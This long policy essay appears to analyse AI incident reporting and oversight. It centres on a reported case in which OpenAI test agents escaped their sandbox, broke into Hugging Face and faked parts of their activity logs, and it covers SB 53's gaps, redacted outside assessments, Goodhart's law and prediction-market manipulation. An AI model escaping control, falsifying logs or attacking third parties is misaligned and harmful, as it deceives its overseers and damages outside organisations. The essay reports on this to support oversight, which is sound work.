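On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. On 21 July, OpenAI said it had been measuring how well its models could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

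The public therefore heard first from the victim and then from the developer. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. California officials did not think SB 53 required a report. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

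Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches within days of OpenAI's announcement, and in early September Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

When a reporting duty has gaps this large, officials also learn little from a developer's silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 developers have an incident like these in a given year. The law covers ten of those 100, nine of the ten report, and none of the other 90 reports voluntarily. Of the 991 silent developers, 91 have had an incident, so a developer's silence should lower an official's estimate only from 10% to about 9%. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

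### The words that excluded it

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The intrusion caused none of these, so it could count only as the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the three conditions for that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI.

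First, the model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this condition much easier to meet.

Second, the deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to draw out hacking skills in a controlled setting and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since "this behavior" refers to deception.

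The third condition is probably the one that excluded the incident. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and "catastrophic" means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The intrusion hurt nobody and caused limited financial loss, and almost any gain in a model's abilities increases the risk a little. Someone could still argue that agents which escape their developer's control and attack another company demonstrate a material increase.

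A company has to report an incident only if it meets all three conditions. If the company's lawyer put the chances of meeting them at 70%, 80% and 30%, and treated them as independent, the chance that the company had to report would be only 17%. The lawyer would also have to make this judgment within 15 days, before anybody had investigated fully. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because reports are meant to help officials find out whether an incident involved deception or revealed a serious risk.

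Even a report on the state's short form would not have included what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, or when it planned to use the unreleased model again. Arnold and Llerena consider these details essential for judging how worrying the incident was.

### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. Reports would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to revise the list, because it will go out of date, and to investigate when a report leaves questions open.

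Arnold and Llerena also try to keep the reporting burden low. A company could send a brief notice while it was still dealing with an incident and a fuller account afterwards. It could report less urgent matters periodically, and regulators could accept anonymised totals for some of them. They would also set minimum standards for companies' risk assessments, so that a duty to report did not discourage rigorous testing.

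OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 before it became law. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

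This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" means that it would apply even if no harm had occurred. But it requires a third party, so an agent that sabotaged safety research inside OpenAI, or copied a model's weights to another of the company's own machines, would apparently fall outside it. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would cover both.

Some people questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra monitoring could burden smaller rivals and protect established companies from competition, but accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. His objection depends on who would have to comply. SB 53 already reserves its strictest duties for large developers, and legislators could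 do the same with a duty to monitor.

When OpenAI made its request, California's legislative session had only days left. The state's two new laws on outside assessment deal with verifiers and auditors, and wider incident reporting was only a proposal in the plan that followed Governor Newsom's September order. A similar intrusion in California would therefore probably still not have to be reported. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January 2027, although New York's regulator can make its own rules.

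### Lessons from aviation, railways and hospitals

Other industries have spent decades deciding which accidents companies should report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare.

A reporting rule limited to major harm leaves out *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Such a rule would have collected fewer than ten of every 1,000 incidents. The rest would also have shown where procedures were failing, and many of them might have caused more harm with slightly worse luck.

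The attack on Hugging Face did real damage, but it was a near miss compared with the catastrophes SB 53 is meant to prevent. The law mainly requires reports of harm that has already happened, so it leaves out most of the evidence that could help officials prevent a worse accident. Nobody knows whether AI has the same proportion of near misses as hospitals, but the incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 were all far below the catastrophic threshold.

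Including near misses makes it harder to set the threshold for reporting. If the threshold is too low, officials may receive more reports than they can read. If it is vague, companies can argue that they have nothing to report. When American car-safety regulators left it unclear which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulators had identified.

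Precise rules can also leave gaps. Some states did not require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. SB 53's requirement for injury or death is precise but leaves out most warnings, while its phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is broad enough for lawyers to dispute its meaning.

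Wei and Heim also find that few systems succeed at both learning from accidents and punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less willing to describe their mistakes. American aviation separates the two tasks. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines but has NASA, which has no power over them, run its voluntary reporting system. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

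Copying that design does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of the country's 800 or so railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely, share little technical information and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme. Making reports compulsory can partly make up for low participation. One analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database are compulsory reports from manufacturers.

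SB 53 mixes the two purposes. Companies report to an emergency office that does not fine them, but the Attorney General, who can sue them, may also handle the reports. A developer unsure whether a near miss qualifies has little reason to volunteer it. California could instead require a short notice of every unauthorised intrusion by an AI system and let a separate body with no power to punish collect confidential reports of near misses. Wei and Heim think pursuing both purposes may well require separate systems, though they did not test whether the benefits would justify the costs in AI.

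### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. About five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

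OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing its tests and its internal safety advisers. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

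Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. The distinction between changing a framework and clarifying it matters because SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify material changes, but not clarifications.

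The Midas Project could make this accusation from public documents alone, which is a real benefit of requiring companies to publish their frameworks. But those documents were not enough to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. A regulator that could test the model directly would have had better evidence, but would still have had to decide how much independent work counts as "long-range".

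### What outside assessors could see

Assessors inside a company can ask questions that a reporting form leaves out, but in 2026 they could do so only if the company allowed it. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face incident, and they learned a good deal about how the agents had behaved. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had responded. Their report therefore could not show what OpenAI's managers knew or when.

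METR had broader access at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not use unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

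METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |
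| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The ranges are wide, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the 95% interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

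The unreleased models were perhaps the most valuable thing METR saw. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of later internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Outsiders could not have learned those scores from chip counts or share prices.

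Access also helped METR look for the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

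Staff opinions alone would have given a very different picture. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for computing time. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions from a survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Regulators who ask companies to report on research automation should be wary of relying mainly on staff surveys.

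The assessment changed some well-informed people's minds. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a large one. Mowshowitz, who already believed progress was accelerating, changed his estimates only slightly.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

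This is a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also covered some of the facts that outsiders most need, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but readers cannot examine the details behind that finding.

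They have to trust METR instead, by its own account "much more than would be ideal". METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

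METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between improving models' capabilities and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew permission midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny therefore lists the division of compute among the things the assessment does not verify. An auditor with legal powers could have insisted on seeing how Anthropic divided its compute.

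### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic described its position differently in four documents over about three months.

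| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | The central estimate was just below 2, but exceeding 2 was plausible |
| Early November | Securities filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Amended securities filing | It had met the threshold |

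METR read both the public and private versions of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models at the time posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

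The difference matters because the threshold is exactly two. If an estimate of 1.97 had a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so it would have put the chance lower. But a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

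In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. This statement is compatible with METR's estimate, published five days earlier, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks while the policy concerns capabilities overall. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

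Investors thus received a clearer statement than readers of the August risk report had, perhaps partly because Anthropic had more evidence by November. Companies that sell shares to the public also face legal consequences for misleading investors about important risks. But the filing gave an AI overseer only Anthropic's conclusion, without the measurements METR had seen.

### Reports the public cannot read

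California may have better information in the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to its Office of Emergency Services. These could resemble the private version of Anthropic's August report, which includes a central estimate and doubts, or they could be as brief as the public version. The state's yearly report on incidents does not have to describe the summaries.

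Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as the two versions of the August report suggest. But it also keeps the public from knowing whether officials received a serious analysis or a few reassuring sentences, and whether they understood it. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing these assessments, even though the federal government would often be better placed to act on a national security threat. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members to see METR's full report.

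A less drastic remedy would be for an independent assessor to read the confidential and public versions of each company's report and publish an opinion on whether they give the same impression. METR did this for Anthropic's August report and could explain the discrepancy without revealing the company's methods. The threat of penalties under SB 53 is unlikely to achieve this. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched Anthropic's central estimate, so the law's good-faith exemption would probably protect it, even though the statement left out how close the company thought it was.

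## What happens once people know a signal is being watched

A company that knows officials will read its risk report can word it with them in mind. Chip orders, job advertisements and market prices avoid this problem only while nobody expects an overseer to act on them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

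### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure, only one of which requires an opponent.

*Regressional* failure comes from luck. Suppose an agency tests 20 models and promises lighter oversight to the one that gives the fewest dangerous answers. The winner is probably safer than average, but it probably also got lucky, so it will tend to do worse on a second test.

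*Extremal* failure happens when a pattern holds in ordinary conditions but not at the extremes. For example, when benchmark scores fall between 40% and 80%, a higher score usually means a more capable model. Close to 100%, the difference between two models' scores may depend mostly on a few questions with faulty answer keys.

*Causal* failure happens when an overseer changes a measure that is correlated with the outcome it wants but doesn't cause it. For example, companies with large safety teams might have fewer accidents because cautious managers both hire such teams and delay risky releases. If a regulator required every company to employ 100 safety staff, reckless managers could comply and still have nearly as many accidents.

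*Adversarial* failure, or gaming, happens when people with other aims learn what the overseer measures and exploit it. Meta's specially tuned leaderboard entry is a documented example. Benchmarks also fail in less deliberate ways. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release, and that researchers have found training-data contamination in widely used tests.

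An agency can correct for luck by testing again, but people gaming a measure will adapt to each correction. Even moderate gaming can ruin a good signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of careful developers publish a detailed safety plan and only 20% of careless ones do. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a plan raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%. Regulators then start rewarding such plans, and half of the careless developers who don't have one pay a consultant to write one. Now 60% of careless developers have a plan, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and a plan raises the probability only from 50% to 57%.

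### Thresholds, chips, advertisements and reports

SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A company planning its first run above that threshold, at 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations, could cut the run by 2% and stay outside the law with almost no loss in performance. It could also train several smaller models to work together, or use less compute for training and more for answering each question. The law already closes two loopholes by counting later fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue. Threshold avoidance is possible but so far undocumented, and it would probably be of little use to the largest developers, because they need bigger training runs to compete.

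An overseer who knew the training totals of many models could look for a cluster just below the threshold. Suppose ten models fell slightly below it and one slightly above. If each model had been equally likely to fall on either side, there would be less than a 1% chance of ten or more falling below.

Hidden chip purchases are a documented problem. American prosecutors have brought several cases over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export restrictions. Sastry and colleagues listed diversion and evasion among the risks of using compute to govern AI. Smuggling also misleads analysts, though that isn't its purpose. Nvidia's accounts still include the smuggled chips, so estimates of the world total remain sound, but national estimates become inaccurate. If 50,000 chips sold in one country end up in another, an analyst who relies on sales records will overestimate the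 first country's stock by 50,000 and underestimate the second's by the same number.

Hiding computing power is much cheaper than faking it. A company that wanted to look larger would have to pay for at least an empty building, but one that wanted to look smaller could rent chips through a company with a different name. A large data centre is therefore strong evidence of computing capacity, while the lack of a visible one is weaker evidence that a developer has little.

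Job advertisements could overstate or conceal a developer's work. A developer could advertise safety jobs it never meant to fill, or hide work on biological weapons risks by recruiting specialists through an agency. An overseer could check whether the safety jobs were filled by comparing the advertisements with staff profiles a few months later.

Narrowly worded reports are harder to classify. Anthropic's public statement about its pace of research was accurate but incomplete. That doesn't establish that the company meant to mislead. The American carmakers that denied defects are a clearer case. A company may need only its lawyers' time to produce a true statement that leaves out something important.

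### Attempts to move market prices

Anyone with money can push a market price, but doing so gives other traders a reason to push it back. If an event has a 30% chance and a manipulator drives the price to 50 cents, an informed trader who sells at that price expects to gain 20 cents per contract. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation can make prices more accurate on average when other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants, because the extra profit encourages people to become informed.

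Early laboratory experiments supported this optimism. In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran markets in an asset that could pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they could work out the payout. The experimenters then gave some traders a bonus that increased with the median price. The others knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

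In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea and Porter (2008) added outside observers to a prediction market and had them forecast an asset's value from its price. Some traders had a reason to mislead the observers and tried to, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate as a result.

The manipulators in those experiments had to bear their own trading losses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed that restraint. Eight ordinary traders each started with 300 units of experimental money and a clue with a two-thirds chance of being right. In most rounds they faced one manipulator, who had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew the true outcome and earned money only when outside forecasters backed the wrong one.

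The manipulators succeeded. With them in the market, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.02, compared with 0.69 without them, or 0.59 when traders had extra cash. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version, so another group of traders might have resisted better. But an AI company facing an expensive delay could resemble these manipulators, since it might know more than other traders and easily afford the losses.

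Real political markets have usually recovered quickly from apparent manipulation. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied two apparent attacks on a contract for George W. Bush's re-election on the exchange TradeSports. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales drove the price from 54 to 10 in about three minutes, but the effect was no longer statistically detectable within five minutes of the first sales. An attack in September lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about an hour.

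Rhode and Strumpf also made planned, random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, totaling about 2% of trading volume. Prices typically recovered within a few hours. In New York's large election betting markets between 1880 and 1944, where party operatives bet openly, prices recovered from suspected attacks within days.

But even a brief attack can achieve its purpose. The one in October 2004 involved about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000. An AI company might need to hold down the price of an accident contract only on the day a legislature votes.

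A trader with enough money can also keep a price from correcting for longer. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examines every trade in Intrade's 2012 presidential market, where people wagered more than $230 million. On election day, one trader placed enormous orders that kept Barack Obama's price from rising much above 70 cents on the dollar. This cost over $375,000 in 90 minutes. Obama's price was meanwhile rising on the rival exchange Betfair, and when the trader paused at about 9 p.m., Intrade's price quickly caught up.

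The same trader lost almost $7 million over the campaign. Rothschild and Sethi suspect manipulation but cannot rule out that the trader sincerely believed Mitt Romney would win. A sincere bettor could have bought Romney contracts more cheaply on Betfair, although Americans would have found that exchange harder to use. Comparing prices with Betfair's made the distortion visible, but contracts on a specialist AI question might trade on only one exchange, leaving no second price to compare.

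### The Manifold experiment

The strongest evidence on smaller markets comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). The study used Manifold, a website where people trade with a currency called mana, which users could turn into charitable donations at $1 per 100 mana. Many of the questions were about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in another until it fell by five, and left the third alone.

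This created a ten-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. Because the assignment was random, any gap that remained later was evidence that the trades were still affecting prices. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, by which time less than half of the original gap had closed.

Rasooly and Rozzi studied only markets that were cheap to manipulate, excluding any that would have cost more than 200 mana, or about $2, to move by five points. They also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, which might have been even easier to manipulate. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, they moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices moved back towards their old levels, possibly faster than in the first experiment, but a gap between the groups remained on each of the six days for which they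 had full data.

These small pushes may have lasted when much larger attacks on election markets faded because a five-point change is easy to mistake for news, while a collapse from 54 to 10 looks wrong to anyone following the election. Election traders also had polls and other exchanges to check. On Manifold, questions that also appeared on Metaculus recovered 47% of the gap within a week, compared with 23% for the rest, although this difference could be due to chance. Markets with more traders recovered 33%, compared with 17% for those with fewer.

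These results suggest that specialist AI markets are more vulnerable than election markets. Few people know much about one company's internal security, and nobody publishes polls about it. But Rasooly and Rozzi caution that high-value markets might not always recover faster, a possibility they did not test. Other traders would need more money to reverse the same price change, and might assume that anyone who had spent so much knew something.

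Hanson's automated market maker can be used to estimate what it would cost a company to manipulate a price. Suppose a contract on an accident at the company trades at 20 cents, which matches the true probability of 20%. The market maker has a setting, *b*, that determines how much money it takes to move the price. If *b* is 100, the company could push the price down to 10 cents by spending about $69 on "no" contracts. It would usually get that money back with a profit, so its average loss would be only $4.44. If informed traders restored the price every day and the company pushed it down again, the company would lose about $1,600 a year on average. The traders would together earn the same $1,600, too little to pay anyone to study the company full time. Raising *b* to 10,000 would multiply these sums by 100, but a company that wanted to avoid an inspection might still consider $160,000 a year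 a bargain.

A company might be able to stop a regulator from using an accurate price without trading at all, just by casting doubt on it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which suspicion of manipulation alone led managers to trust prices less and choose worse policies.

### How a regulator's reaction distorts the price

A price can mislead a regulator even when every trader is honest and well informed. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) explains why with the example of a board that watches its company's share price to judge the chief executive. If investors expect the board to replace a bad executive, they pay more for the shares. A middling price may then mean either that the executive is bad and about to leave, or that the executive is not bad enough to replace. This *feedback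 problem* arises whenever people expect an overseer to act on a price and correct the problem it reveals.

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards whenever the underlying risk of an AI accident exceeds 20%, and the safeguards halve the risk. A contract pays $1 if the accident happens. Traders know the underlying risk and how the regulator will respond, so the price reflects the risk that remains after any safeguards.

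| Underlying risk | Does the regulator act? | Remaining risk | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 5% | 5 cents |
| 15% | No | 15% | 15 cents |
| 30% | Yes | 15% | 15 cents |
| 50% | Yes | 25% | 25 cents |

Every price between 10 and 20 cents fits two levels of underlying risk. At 15 cents, for example, the risk could be 15%, in which case the regulator should do nothing, or 30%, in which case she should act. Prices below 10 cents always mean a low risk, and prices above 20 cents always mean a risk above 40%.

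The regulator cannot solve this by acting only when the price exceeds 20 cents. If the underlying risk is 30%, no price is consistent with what she will do. At 30 cents she will act, so the contract is worth only 15 cents. But if the price falls to 15 cents, she will not act, and the contract is worth 30 cents again.

She can solve it with information of her own. If the price is 15 cents and her inspectors estimate the risk at 27%, give or take five points, the underlying risk must be 30%. In this example, an estimate always within five points of the truth would be enough at any price, because the two possible risks are always more than ten points apart. Bond and colleagues therefore describe market prices and an overseer's own information as complements. If her information is less precise, the overseer may misread the market and act too often or too rarely. If it is very poor, their model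 has no consistent market price.

Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, argue that speculators may trade less on what they know if the government will react to the price. Suppose the contract costs 10 cents and a researcher discovers that the risk is 30%. If nobody intervenes, each contract she buys is worth 30 cents, a gain of 20. If her purchases alert the regulator and the safeguards halve the risk, she gains only 5 cents. She may decide the research isn't worth her time, even though the warning would be useful to the public.

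### Contracts on the regulator's decision

One solution is to open a second market on whether the regulator will act. If the accident contract trades at 15 cents and traders are sure she will act, the underlying risk must be 30%. If they are sure she won't, it must be 15%. In general:

price of accident contract = underlying risk × (1 − ½ × probability that the regulator acts)

Bond and colleagues prove that, in their model, this solves the problem no matter how poor the regulator's own information is. But they assume traders know the underlying risk, which is unlikely for an unreleased AI model. The contract also needs a public, verifiable action to settle it, so it would not work for a confidential order.

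Conditional markets, where trades stand only if a stated condition is met, could measure the underlying risk even more directly, but only if traders think the regulator might not act. One market would forecast accidents if she acts, and the other would forecast accidents if she does not. The price in the "no action" market should equal the underlying risk. If that risk is 30%, the prices should be 15 cents with action and 30 cents without, and if it is 15%, they should be 7.5 and 15 cents. But if the risk is 30% and everyone is sure the regulator will act, traders expect the exchange to refund every trade in the "no action" market, so nobody has a reason to correct a wrong price there.

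A useful testing law could also look harmful in a conditional market because the regulator's decision may reveal something traders don't know. Suppose traders think the underlying risk is equally likely to be 15% or 30%, and they expect inspectors to discover which is correct. The regulator will act only if the risk is 30%, and the safeguards would then halve it to 15%. Both contracts therefore trade at 15 cents, which makes the safeguards appear useless.

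A regulator could avoid this by deciding some cases by lottery and letting trades stand only in those. Traders could then infer nothing about the risk from her decision, and the prices would be 11.25 cents with safeguards and 22.5 cents without them, correctly showing that safeguards halve the risk. However, the lottery would sometimes require her to leave a dangerous model without safeguards. If she used it in only one case in 50, traders would also have very little reason to research the question.

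### Secrecy, random audits and penalties

Secrecy works well for tests. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping some test questions under strict access controls, replacing questions every month, and generating new ones while a test is running. A developer cannot train a model on questions that do not exist yet. Reporting laws leave less room for secrecy, because companies must know what to report. An agency could keep secret which passive signals it watches, but companies might work them out from its decisions, and the public could not check its reasoning.

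Whether a regulator should hide her own opinion from traders is less clear. In Bond and colleagues' model, publishing her estimate before trading starts prevents some misunderstandings if the estimate is already fairly precise. But companies that expect publication may give her inspectors less access, which would make her estimates worse. Bond and Goldstein conclude in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that governments do best to limit transparency in some respects.

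Random audits make it harder for a company to prepare a misleading picture for inspectors. They also give regulators the independent information they need to interpret a price. Whether audits discourage cheating depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Suppose a misleading report would let a developer launch a month earlier and earn an extra $20 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million. If audits caught one violation in ten, the expected penalty would be $30 million, more than the gain.

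Penalties work only when a regulator can prove that someone broke a rule. Stopping a training run just below a threshold is legal, and so is failing to fill an advertised job. Manipulating a market may be illegal, but a trader can always say the bet was sincere. Rothschild and Sethi could not determine whether that was true even with data on every Intrade transaction.

### Which sources are hardest to distort?

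What happens once people know a signal is being watched depends on who wants to mislead the overseer and in which direction. The costs below come from the estimates and examples above, or are rough judgements where no estimate exists.

| Source | Who could distort it | How | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, to look larger | Developer or owner | Build an empty shell | About $1.2 billion per 100 megawatts |
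| Data centres, to look smaller | Developer or chip buyer | Rent through another company, or smuggle chips | Moderate, with a risk of prosecution for smuggling |
| Training-compute threshold | Developer close to it | Train slightly less | Almost nothing |
| Job advertisements | Developer | Advertise jobs it will not fill | Very little |
| Company report | Developer | Word it narrowly | Lawyers' time, plus a penalty if it is provably false |
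| Voluntary outside assessment | Developer | Limit its scope or redact it | Some loss of trust |
| Small prediction market | Anyone with an interest | Trade against the evidence | A few dollars to thousands |
| Forecasting panel | A group of panellists | Agree on false answers | Lost prizes and reputation |
| Government bond yields | Governments and central banks | Borrow or trade on a huge scale | Far more than an AI company would spend |

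Government bonds and large data centres are the hardest signals to fake, but neither shows whether a developer's safeguards work. Company reports and outside assessments can address that directly, though the developer controls much of what goes into them. Compulsory access would make an assessment harder to distort, because the developer could no longer decide which questions the assessors may ask.

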